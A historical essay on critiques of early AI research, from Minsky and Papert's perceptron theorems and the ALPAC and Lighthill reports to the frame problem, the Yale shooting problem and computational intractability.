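Units that can be connected to pixels anywhere in the image do better, but not well enough. Suppose we blacken every other row. The figure is then connected only if each row in between has at least one black pixel to bridge it. A machine that detects connectedness could therefore check all those rows at once, and another polynomial argument shows that this task has no fixed order. Liu explains that the order of connectedness must grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of pixels. Minsky and Papert reckoned that for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, with edges that wrap round, some units would have to be connected to many hundreds of pixels. By contrast, a step-by-step program can trace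 the figure while storing only two positions.

Some of their results were favourable to perceptrons. Units connected to at most four pixels are enough to compute the number of pieces minus the number of holes in an image of any size. This equals the number of black pixels, minus the number of adjacent black pairs, plus the number of black two-by-two squares. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, maintains that more than half the book consists of "pro-perceptron" findings.

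Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about machines with several adjustable layers. They gave only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. They also allowed that somebody might find a powerful convergence theorem for such machines. In a 1971 report aimed at funding agencies, they conceded that virtually nothing was known about what networks with a hidden layer can compute, but they expected such networks to do little more than a low-order perceptron.

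### When researchers left the field

Bernard Widrow of Stanford University and his student Marcian Hoff published their own learning rule for a single layer in 1960. Widrow's group then worked on networks with two adjustable layers. He told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By about 1965 he had found that the single-layer rule worked very well in antennas that learn to ignore a jamming signal, and he left neural networks to work on them. Engineers at Bell Laboratories later used the rule to cancel echoes on telephone lines.

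A group at the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had built a learning machine called Minos. By 1965 or 1966 the group was running out of money, and it had not managed to train a second layer either. It turned to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules in an ordinary computer program. The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them the programming language used in symbolic AI, and built a mobile robot called Shakey. Nils Nilsson, a leading member of the group, thought they had taken neural networks about as far as they could. In Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, he says the whole field declined for the same reason, that nobody at the time could work out how to train several layers.

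Olazaran interviewed these people more than twenty years later, and researchers who leave a subject may prefer to remember a technical reason. But what they wrote at the time agrees with what they told him. Nilsson wrote in his 1965 book that no efficient rules existed for training a layered machine thoroughly. Rosenblatt listed fifteen unsolved problems in his 1962 book, including how to train the earlier layers. He counted the separation of a figure from its background among the "most baffling impediments" to progress, a problem that Minsky and Papert analysed as connectedness seven years later. Their theorems can't have surprised him much. Minsky and Papert added a proof that a bigger machine of the same kind would not overcome the difficulty.

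Rosenblatt worked until his last years on a perceptron called Tobermory, which he hoped would see, hear and speak. He wanted to build on a much larger scale but could not get the money. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that the office had some $40,000 or $50,000 to offer in the 1960s. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could provide hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before Minsky and Papert's book came out, and thought one reason was that Rosenblatt did not promise practical applications.

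Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, gave a different account in a 1971 tribute. He said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in support until the Mansfield Amendment, a clause in the Pentagon's 1970 budget that required military-funded research to have direct military relevance. Olazaran could not establish exactly when the support ended, but neither man blamed the book. The growth of American science funding had also been slowing since about 1965, before the wider cuts of the 1970s.

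### How the proofs came to settle the matter

By 1969, hardly anyone was both willing and able to answer Minsky and Papert. Widrow told Olazaran that they had defined the perceptron narrowly enough to prove it could do nothing, and that their results were "pretty much irrelevant" to the networks he had worked on. But he had moved on to other work and did not consider replying. Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident in July 1971.

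Rosenblatt's colleague David Block, a mathematician, replied in a 1970 review. He pointed out that people can't perceive parity or connectedness at a glance either. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph contains an even number of dots, and the cover of *Perceptrons* showed two spiral patterns, one connected and one not, that are almost impossible to tell apart by eye. Rosenblatt wanted to imitate human perception, so in Block's view the perceptron's failures at these tasks did not count against him. Block also objected that Minsky and Papert had treated the simple perceptron as the finished structure, when Rosenblatt's group had regarded it as a first step towards networks with more layers and feedback.

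Olazaran concludes that people came to read the proofs as a verdict on all neural networks because symbolic AI had already won the competition for money and researchers. His school of sociology holds that a scientific dispute ends when one side can no longer find allies, and he argues that nothing in Minsky and Papert's case was intrinsically compelling. That is a fair description of their judgement about multilayer networks, for which they had no proof, but it goes too far for the theorems, whose mathematics Block and Widrow did not dispute.

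Even so, the argument had more influence than the book's date suggests. Minsky had been criticising perceptrons since the late 1950s, in quarrels with Rosenblatt at conferences and in a prominent 1961 paper. The researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that these criticisms had damaged the field by the mid-1960s. Minsky was also a consultant to the SRI group. Charles Rosen, a member of the group, recalled that selling the Shakey project to ARPA took up to two years, and that some of the people they had to convince disliked perceptrons and knew the group's background.

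The book was also partly an attempt to change what got funded. Papert admits that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and that he and Minsky thought neural networks were wasting money and effort. He retells the popular account of events as the story of Snow White, in which ARPA's money makes symbolic AI jealous of her sister and she sends two huntsmen to kill her. In his telling, the huntsmen brought back a pig's heart, meaning that he and Minsky had shown serious limits in one class of network, but their book misleadingly suggested that this class was central to the subject. He puts most of the blame on the culture of AI, in which researchers preferred to judge a method good or bad in general rather than ask which tasks it suited.

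Few people seem to have checked what the book proved. Liu had heard of it as a deadly weapon that killed neural networks, but found a work of discrete mathematics with no experiments and only two chapters on learning. In 1994 Minsky compared it to the Necronomicon, an imaginary book of magic in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, because people often cited it but never read it.

Neural network research nearly halted for more than a decade, with only a few small groups carrying on. AI research as a whole kept its goal but changed its main method. *Perceptrons* did not start either change, but it probably prolonged both, because after 1969 anyone who preferred not to fund or enter the neural network field could point to a proof.

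### Backpropagation

Researchers in the 1960s could not train hidden units because they had no way to work out how much each one contributed to an error. Training examples specify the correct outputs, but not what each hidden unit should do. Thresholds make this harder because a unit's output is either 0 or 1. A small change to a weight usually leaves the output the same, so it doesn't show whether to raise or lower the weight.

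Backpropagation replaces each threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1. The network's error then changes smoothly with every weight, so we can use calculus to measure the effect of each one. Suppose that raising a hidden unit's weight slightly increases its output by 0.002, that the final output rises by half as much, and that the error falls by twice the rise in the final output. The error then falls by 0.002 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.002. If the hidden unit feeds several others, we add up the effects along every path. By working backwards from the output, a computer can find these effects for all the weights in one pass and then move each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Widrow and Hoff had come close to this in 1960, because their rule measured the error before applying the threshold. But their units still had an all-or-nothing output, so they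 could not carry the calculation back to an earlier layer.

The method became widely known in 1986 through *Parallel Distributed Processing*, by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and colleagues. One of their networks learned XOR using hidden units after 2,232 presentations of the four possible inputs. They wrote that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about machines with several layers was misplaced.

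Papert was not persuaded. He thought 2,232 presentations was a lot for such a simple task, and warned that the new theories might rest on "quicksand", because nobody had shown that networks which solved toy problems would still work at a realistic size. He also noted that the influential demonstrations ran on small computers and could easily have been done in 1970. If he was right, the field had lacked an idea in those years, or people looking for one, rather than hardware. In a later interview, Minsky called it a "false rumor" that new training methods had overcome the limits, and complained that as a result nobody was studying what networks with many layers cannot do.

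The theorems on XOR, parity and connectedness still held for the machines they described, but they assume that a single output unit combines all the local evidence in one step. A network with more layers doesn't have to work that way. To find the parity of 400 pixels, we can pair them off and compute the XOR of each pair with one hidden unit, as above, then pair off the results and repeat. This takes nine rounds, and no unit needs more than three inputs. Few people wanted to use neural networks to compute parity anyway.

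Backpropagation also lacked the convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had asked for. It can settle on weights that are not the best, and theorists later proved that training even small networks is intractable in the worst case. Researchers used it anyway because it worked on the problems they cared about. Developers now train networks with many billions of weights with it, so Papert's doubts about scale were wrong.

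## Machine translation, Dreyfus and the Lighthill report, 1960–1974

Unlike Minsky and Papert, the critics who did most harm to machine translation in the United States and to AI research in Britain had no proofs. They argued from poor results, high costs and obstacles that nobody knew how to overcome, and funders acted on what they wrote.

### The promises made at Dartmouth

The results looked poor partly because researchers had promised so much. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months the next summer at Dartmouth College studying what they called "artificial intelligence". They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve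 themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these goals that summer.

Armstrong and colleagues argue that this was the most reliable forecast anyone could have found at the time. Rochester had designed IBM's 701 computer and Shannon had founded information theory. All four were used to solving complicated problems by building a simple model and improving it until it worked. The proposal was also careful in places, for instance in noting that searching through every possibility is inefficient. Understanding an English sentence turned out to be much harder for computers than calculations that took people years of training. It was natural to assume the opposite, because computers could already do those calculations and any child can understand a sentence.

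Some doubt was justified even then. Philosophers had long pointed out how complicated the mind is. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes, so anyone who expected such a machine to think was assuming that most of the brain's activity was unnecessary for intelligence.

### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

Translation was the first of these tasks to attract substantial funding. In 1952 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, then at MIT, was probably the only person who spent more than half his time on it. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the worldwide effort had grown to 200 to 250 full-time workers and $3 million a year. He visited most of the American groups that autumn and reviewed their work in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960).

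Many of the groups were aiming for fully automatic, high-quality translation, meaning output as good as an average qualified translator's, without human editing. Bar-Hillel believed he had "an almost full-fledged demonstration" that they would never achieve it. He set it out in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*.

In his example, a boy called John is looking for his toy box and finds it. The story continues with "The box was in the pen" and ends with John very happy. In English "pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator into most other languages has to choose between them. Readers choose the playpen without noticing. Grammar doesn't help a computer make this choice, because "pen" is a noun in both senses.

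Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, had suggested looking at more of the surrounding words until only one meaning was possible. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for human readers because they already know how big things are. They know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen, a fact that isn't in the story. Associations between words can also mislead. A program that takes "inkstand" as a sign that "pen" means a writing instrument will interpret "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but misinterpret "The inkstand was in the pen".

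Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the right inference at the right moment.

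Bar-Hillel accepted that such sentences might be rare, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But if they turned up at all, a system claimed to match a human translator would need a human editor. He also thought early progress had misled people about how much work was left. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible combinations of meanings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three meanings each, only 3⁴ = 81 combinations remain. But those four words are the hard ones, and he expected them to take many times the effort of the other sixteen.

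Bar-Hillel did not want translation research to end. He recommended that people who needed translations soon build systems in which a machine and a human editor share the work. He later became more pessimistic and wrote that the quality of unaided machine translation would "never approach" that of qualified translators (Bar-Hillel, 1962).

### The ALPAC report

In October 1963 the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation, which paid for most of the American research, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The following April the Academy formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. One member, Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, had worked on machine translation and had already agreed with the "main outlines" of Bar-Hillel's critique (Oettinger, 1963).

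In *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee examined an Air Force unit that translated about 100,000 words of Russian a day by computer and employed people to correct the output. This cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for the unit's own human translators and $33 for outside contractors. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency that used freelance translators, charged $16 per 1,000 words of English, and experts judged its translations to be better. A faster computer would have saved little, because over 70 per cent of the machine system's cost came from correcting the translations and laying them out with their figures and equations.

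The machine system was also slow, taking 109 days for an average document. Contractors usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days for every 1,000 words, or 78 days for a document of 10,000 words.

To assess accuracy, the committee relied on a study that tested readers on different translations of the same Russian documents. Physics readers who used uncorrected machine output were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than those who used human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. With corrected output, the gaps narrowed to 3, 11 and 13 per cent respectively.

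The committee also found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee concluded that useful machine translation was not in prospect. Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT, had written that the field had met a "semantic barrier" and that a machine would have to understand what it was translating. This was essentially Bar-Hillel's obstacle, and Yngve had reason to play it down because he still hoped to succeed.

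According to Hutchins (1996), the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years and convinced other scientists that the subject was hopeless. Nelson (1967) found only a few American institutions still working on it. But the decline had begun earlier. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's ended in 1964. Georgetown University, whose system the committee criticised, had received no funding after 1963. A group at Wayne State University carried on until 1972, and one at the University of Texas until 1975.

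The committee was right about the systems it examined, and Hutchins agrees that their quality did not justify the money. But he objects that the committee considered only the American government's need to read Russian and ignored the needs of international business. It also made an unfair comparison by printing clumsy translations of a real article on space biology next to neat sentences from a 1954 demonstration that could handle almost nothing else.

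These findings were a good reason to stop funding machine translation for its expected savings, but they gave little reason to end the research, and the committee did not recommend ending it. The committee wanted the government to support the study of language by computer as a science, and Pierce suggested $2.5 to $3 million a year. The Academy had asked him for a statement on this support because it feared that people who read only the report would cut off that work too.

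### The premise that failed

Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next word in very large amounts of text, now correctly interpret "pen" in Bar-Hillel's example as a playpen. In 2026 anyone with a phone can instantly translate a letter or a news article, and between widely used languages the result is often as good as a competent translator's. Translations are worse for languages with little written text to learn from. People still pay human translators to check contracts and medical documents, where one mistake can have serious consequences.

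Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires knowledge of the world, but wrong that nobody could put that knowledge at a machine's disposal. He imagined people writing out an encyclopedia, along with rules for drawing inferences from it, and nobody has managed to do that on the scale he thought necessary. But people who write about toy boxes and playpens know how big these objects are, so their sentences contain plenty of indirect evidence about size. Training adjusts a network's weights until they reflect regularities of this kind, without anyone having to list the facts.

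Bar-Hillel came close to anticipating this. Elsewhere in his review, he wrote that no machine would consistently translate well unless its program enabled it to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word". But he also warned his colleagues against overestimating statistics, which modern systems use to learn from text. One of his objections to relying on probabilities still applies. If a program always prints a smooth and likely translation, the reader has few clues about which sentences are wrong.

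### Dreyfus against the Dartmouth forecast

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI as a whole in "Alchemy and AI", a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He described a pattern in which an early success led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade in the same way, because he thought people and computers worked very differently. People, he argued, use context to resolve the many ambiguities in language, and they recognise objects by processes they aren't conscious of. He concluded that a program that did well on a simple task might be no closer to doing what people do.

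Armstrong and colleagues compared this with the Dartmouth proposal and found Dreyfus far more accurate. He was right about the next decades, often for the right reasons. By the usual standards he should have done worse, since he had no background in computing and was contradicting people who did. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that researchers in 1965 should at least have become less certain and watched to see whether the pattern continued.

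They also find that Dreyfus went too far in claiming that "the boundary may be near" for digital computers and advising researchers to think about other kinds of machines. They point out that by 2014 digital computers could beat everyone at chess and produce understandable translations of most passages. The neural networks behind today's language models also run on digital computers. The difficulties Dreyfus described were real for the programs of his day, but he had no good argument that other programs would fail.

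The Dartmouth group's predictions also look better now than they did in 2014, when Armstrong and colleagues wrote that machines had still not accomplished the tasks in the proposal. Machines now use language fluently and solve problems that only people could solve before. The group was right that this was possible, though it badly underestimated how long it would take.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

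In Britain the critic was advising the main funder, the Science Research Council. The council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and researchers at Edinburgh were pressing for an expensive American computer. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to people, and the council published his assessment with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (1973).

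Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or assemble products. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Both had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. Category B, which he called "Building Robots", was supposed to connect the other two. It included programs that played chess or moved imaginary blocks around a table. Lighthill found its results so discouraging that he doubted whether AI was a single subject.

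Lighthill's one general explanation for the disappointments was that researchers had failed to appreciate the "combinatorial explosion". Suppose a program makes plans by trying every possible sequence of actions, and has ten actions to choose from at each step. There are 100,000 (10⁵) plans with five steps, ten billion (10¹⁰) with ten and 10²⁰ with twenty. In general, n choices at each of r steps give nʳ sequences. A computer a million times faster can look only six steps further in the same time. A program that works on a toy problem may therefore be useless on a slightly bigger one.

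Researchers dealt with this by using heuristics, which are rules of thumb for ignoring unpromising choices. If a heuristic cuts the ten choices at each step to two, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans with ten steps. The number of plans still grows exponentially, passing eight billion at 33 steps, but much more slowly. Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but not that they counted as machine intelligence, because people had to supply them. He wrote of chess programs, which then played like good amateurs, that "the intelligence contribution is human".

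Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied in the same volume that AI researchers had known about the explosion for years, and that one purpose of category B was to find out how to use heuristics. He thought B should stand for "basic" research, because most of the ideas used in the other two categories came from it. He pointed out that nobody could yet tell whether heuristics would be enough for very large stores of knowledge. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight.

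Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, accepted Lighthill's main conclusions and doubted that there were many general principles of intelligence to find. McCarthy, writing from the United States, objected in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill's three categories left out the main aim of AI, which was to study problem solving for its own sake, whether a brain or a machine does it. But he admitted that colleagues often published programs without explaining how they worked, and that inventors of general methods had made predictions that failed.

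The combinatorial explosion was a real obstacle, and the theory of NP-completeness was just beginning to give it a mathematical form. Lighthill forecast fairly well. He reported a general view that nobody would build a general system able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge before the end of the century, and nobody did. He was less reliable on particular tasks. He thought that reading handwritten characters was "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques.

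Lighthill's argument did not justify giving up category B. It showed that a program cannot succeed by trying every possibility, an approach hardly anyone still proposed. If programs needed large amounts of knowledge, as he said, then researchers had to find out how a machine could store, use and eventually acquire it. His scheme had no place for such basic research unless it served automation or the study of the brain.

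A later introduction to the Lighthill report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Research continued on a smaller scale, and the next major effort began only after a meeting in September 1982, as part of Alvey, a government computing programme.

It is uncertain how much of this Lighthill caused. According to the historian Jon Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), people have seen Lighthill's criticisms as a major cause of the slowdown. But the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), drawing on Agar's work, notes that the council had given Lighthill "quite a strong steer" about what it expected him to find. British AI was also already weak. Even Sutherland, who defended the field, thought that much of the British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and that there were too few good researchers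 to make a sudden grant of £1 million worthwhile.

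## Logic-based AI and computational intractability, 1969–2001

John McCarthy spent much of his career trying to work out how to write the universal encyclopedia for machines that Bar-Hillel had called chimerical. He proposed to express common-sense knowledge as sentences of mathematical logic and let a computer deduce what to do. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that would choose its actions by proving that a strategy would achieve its goal.

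Logic was attractive because it separates a fact from its uses. A program that stores the sentence "solid objects do not pass through walls" can use it to plan a route or to explain why a ball bounced back, even if the programmer thought of neither use. Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, found this argument compelling but rejected most of what McCarthy's side, known as the "logicists", built on it.

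### The frame problem

The programme soon ran into a difficulty that McCarthy and Hayes named the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with one axiom that painting an object gives it a new colour and another that moving an object gives it a new position. Suppose someone paints a chair blue and then moves it to the garden. A program with these axioms can deduce that the chair is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither axiom rules out that moving a chair changes its colour.

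The programmer can add a "frame axiom" stating that moving an object does not change its colour. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a domain with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N frame axioms. For 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 axioms. The frame problem is how to represent what stays the same without writing all of them.

People seem to assume that things stay as they are unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Classical logic cannot express this assumption because it is monotonic, meaning a new axiom never cancels an old conclusion. If a program has deduced that a blue chair will still be blue after someone moves it, the program cannot withdraw that conclusion when told that the chair was moved into a vat of green paint.

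In 1980 researchers published three "nonmonotonic" logics that allow such withdrawals. Raymond Reiter's default logic has rules of the form "if A is known, and B is consistent with everything known, conclude C". This is circular, since what is known depends on which rules apply. Reiter therefore took a candidate set of conclusions, applied only the rules whose B is consistent with it, and checked whether they generated exactly that set. He called a set that passed this test an extension.

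A theory can have several extensions. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) gives an example in which Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Nixon was both. He is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other, so a cautious program draws no conclusion about whether he was a pacifist.

McCarthy's own method, circumscription, uses a predicate meaning "abnormal". A single axiom states that any fact true before an event remains true afterwards, unless it is abnormal with respect to that event. The program then uses only the minimal models, which are the states of affairs that satisfy the axioms and in which no abnormality could be removed without adding another. McCarthy hoped this would solve the frame problem.

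### The Yale shooting problem

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, of Yale University, tested these logics on a very small story. A man, whom later writers call Fred, is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at him. They used four axioms:

- Fred is alive at the start.
- After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
- If the gun is loaded when someone fires it, Fred dies, and his being alive is abnormal with respect to the shot.
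- Any fact that is not abnormal with respect to an event remains true after it.

We can work forwards from the start. Nothing forces us to treat Fred's being alive as abnormal with respect to loading, so after loading he is alive and the gun is loaded. Nothing makes either fact abnormal with respect to waiting, so both are still true after the wait. The shot then kills him. The only abnormality is the one the third axiom requires.

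But we can also work backwards, starting with the assumption that the shot is normal. Fred then survives it, so by the third axiom the gun cannot have been loaded when it went off. It was loaded before the wait, so by the fourth axiom its being loaded must have been abnormal with respect to waiting.

| | After loading | After waiting | After firing | Only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | the shot ends Fred's life |
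| Unintended | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded | alive | the wait unloads the gun |

Each model has one abnormality, and every possible model has at least one, so both are minimal. Circumscription supports only conclusions that hold in every minimal model, so the program can deduce that Fred is either alive or dead, but not which. Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in Reiter's logic and in a third logic, which McDermott had developed with Jon Doyle.

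The result surprised Hanks and McDermott. In the Nixon example two rules conflict, and it is hard to see what else a logic could conclude. The shooting story has only one default rule, and the right answer is obvious. People reach it by making their assumptions in chronological order, but none of the three logics could express that preference. Yoav Shoham and Vladimir Lifschitz had already proposed new logics that could. Hanks and McDermott replied that a researcher who must work out the right preference before designing an axiom to produce it learns nothing from the axiom.

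### McDermott's break and the repairs

McDermott went further in "A Critique of Pure Reason", which appeared in 1987 with replies from other researchers. He had been a prominent logicist, and Reichgelt (1987) lists him as one in a review of the paper. He now argued that very few interesting inferences are deductions, and that logicists were wrong to think they could write down what a program must know before writing the program. One defence of logic was that a second set of axioms could guide the use of the first. McDermott thought anyone who wrote such axioms in enough detail to be useful would simply be programming.

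McDermott's critique did not change McCarthy's mind. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), written before McDermott's paper was published, he wrote that his group already had two formalisms that dealt with "Fred's death", one of them very simple. He thought McDermott might still find a problem that took years to solve, but that logic was "the only game in town". A draft in his files, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), answers the point about deduction with an example from geometry. Someone who has never studied geometry can see from a picture that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles. That is not a deduction, but Euclid's methods made it possible to treat it as one. The draft says that doing the same for common sense might take a very long time.

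Others thought McDermott's criticism was too mild. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, pointed out that logic can verify a line of reasoning but does not help a program find one. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with the criticism but still wanted researchers to specify a program's knowledge before implementing it.

Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's co-author in 1969, denied that the logic had gone wrong. In an exchange with Shanahan (Shanahan and Hayes 1998), he observed that the axioms contain no information about waiting. If you saw someone take a loaded gun behind a curtain, and it later failed to fire, you would conclude that somebody had unloaded it there. We are sure that waiting does not unload a gun because we know that bullets are solid and do not leak out of metal. Hayes wanted researchers to write down that kind of knowledge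 instead of looking for a general principle to replace it. If he was right, the programme was sound in theory but needed far more axioms than anyone had planned.

The most direct repair avoided defaults. For each property, the programmer lists every action that can change it, for example "if a gun stops being loaded, someone has fired or unloaded it". Waiting is not on the list, so ordinary deduction shows that the gun is still loaded after a wait. Reiter published a version of this method in 1991, building on work by Andrew Haas and on Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (1990). The method suits domains in which the programmer knows what every action does. Indirect effects, such as a man's shirt moving with him when he walks into a room, are harder to handle.

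Reiter's default logic also recovered. Lifschitz points out in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that Hanks and McDermott had tested a translation of McCarthy's abnormality axioms into Reiter's notation. They had not tested the default Reiter proposed in 1980, by which a property persists if its persistence is consistent with everything else. This defence is incomplete, because *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, derives the same anomaly from a default about persistence itself.

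Changing the other axioms removes the anomaly. In classical logic, "If the gun is loaded, the shot kills Fred" also implies that if Fred survives, the gun was not loaded. The unintended outcome depends on this inference. If we replace the axiom with a one-way rule, a program can infer Fred's death from a loaded gun but cannot infer anything about the gun from Fred's survival. No rule then allows it to conclude that the gun became unloaded during the wait, so only the intended outcome remains.

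One-way rules of this kind already existed in the programming language Prolog, which treats a statement as false if an attempt to prove it fails. In 1987 researchers noticed that such programs correspond to Reiter's defaults, so partial implementations of his logic were already running before he published it. By 2001 a program called the RCS Advisor was using a version of his default to check whether the Space Shuttle's thrusters could still manoeuvre it after several faults. Its developers preferred defaults to lists of causes because flipping a switch on the shuttle had many indirect effects.

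The shooting problem therefore ruled out much less than Hanks and McDermott believed. They wrote that nonmonotonic logics were "inherently incapable" of this reasoning, but showed only that one natural way of writing the axioms fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical frame problem was more or less solved by 1997.

### Proofs of intractability

McDermott had also complained that nonmonotonic logic is uncomputable. Before a program can apply a default, it has to establish that some statement does not follow from its axioms, and Church and Turing had proved that no method can do this for every set of axioms in ordinary logic. Researchers could avoid that problem by using only true-or-false statements about a fixed list of objects, but the theory of NP-completeness then applied.

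In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability (SAT). His proof describes a computer's run in statements such as "memory cell 7 holds a 1 at step 12". It adds conditions that make each step follow from the one before, and a final condition that the computer accepts the proposed solution. The solution is left unspecified, so all the conditions can be met only if some solution exists. In 1972 Richard Karp used reductions to prove that 21 well-known problems are NP-complete, including finding a round trip that visits every point of a network once.

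The result applied directly to deduction, the logicists' basic operation. A conclusion follows from a set of facts exactly when no assignment of true and false makes all the facts true and the conclusion false. A program that could always carry out such deductions quickly could also solve SAT quickly, which would mean that P equals NP.

Planning is harder still. Tom Bylander proved in the early 1990s that deciding whether any plan reaches a goal is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Planning is hard partly because even the shortest plan can be very long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, or over a million for 20.

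Switching from logic to probability did not avoid intractability. By the late 1980s many researchers were using Bayesian networks, which record how likely each event is given its direct causes. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating probabilities in them is NP-hard. To translate a SAT problem into a network, we let a coin toss decide whether each statement is true and add an event that occurs only if every condition is met. This event has a probability above zero exactly when the problem has a solution. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximating such probabilities is NP-hard in general.

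Some researchers responded by restricting what a program could express. In 1984 Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque studied a language for descriptions such as "a person whose children are all doctors". A program could quickly decide whether one description was a special case of another. Allowing phrases like "whose *male* children are all doctors" made the task intractable in the worst case. Doyle and Ramesh Patil objected in 1991 that languages restricted enough to be fast could not define many concepts that medicine needs. Users of Bayesian networks relied on exact methods that are fast when few events depend on each other, or estimated probabilities by random sampling. Neither approach works on every network, but many useful networks are not among the hardest.

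### Satisfiability in practice

SAT became the clearest test of how much these proofs mattered. Some early experiments had suggested that random instances were usually easy. In 1992 David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Levesque showed that their difficulty depends on how one generates them. They generated conditions with three randomly chosen variables each, such as "a, or not b, or c", and ran a standard search procedure, which tries a value for a variable, works out the consequences and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction.

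The program soon found a solution when there were few conditions for each variable, because almost every instance had many solutions. It also finished quickly when there were many conditions, because contradictions appeared early and it could soon prove that there was no solution. The hard instances had about 4.3 conditions per variable, and roughly half of them had a solution. Near that ratio, the program might make many guesses before discovering that an early one was wrong.

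The same researchers also tried a method called GSAT, which starts from a random assignment and repeatedly changes the variable whose change leaves the fewest conditions unmet. It solved hard random instances about ten times larger than the standard procedure could handle, but it could never prove that an instance had no solution. Selman and Henry Kautz then used SAT for planning. They fixed the number of steps and translated the question of whether a plan of that length exists into a list of conditions.

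The next advance was to learn from failed guesses. Suppose a program guesses that a, c and d are true and b is false, and reaches a contradiction that depends only on a and d. It adds the condition "not both a and d" and never tries that pair again, whatever the values of b and c. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah built a solver around this idea in 1996. In 2001 a group at Princeton released Chaff, which concentrated on variables from recently learned conditions and spent much less time on bookkeeping. On difficult problems it was ten to a hundred times faster than earlier solvers, and engineers soon used such programs routinely to check chip designs.

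Cook's 1971 theorem still held in 2001, but industrial problems contain regularities that a SAT solver can exploit, while random problems near the critical ratio of clauses to variables do not. A solver that handles a circuit with many thousands of variables can fail on a random instance with a few hundred. SAT-solving techniques also helped the logicists, since current programs for reasoning with Reiter's defaults are based on SAT solvers.

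### Why the programme declined

Logic-based AI did not stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), McCarthy's project has mostly been absorbed into knowledge representation, the more practical study of how programs store and use information. But from the 1990s, most AI researchers no longer expected to reach general intelligence by writing common-sense knowledge in logic.

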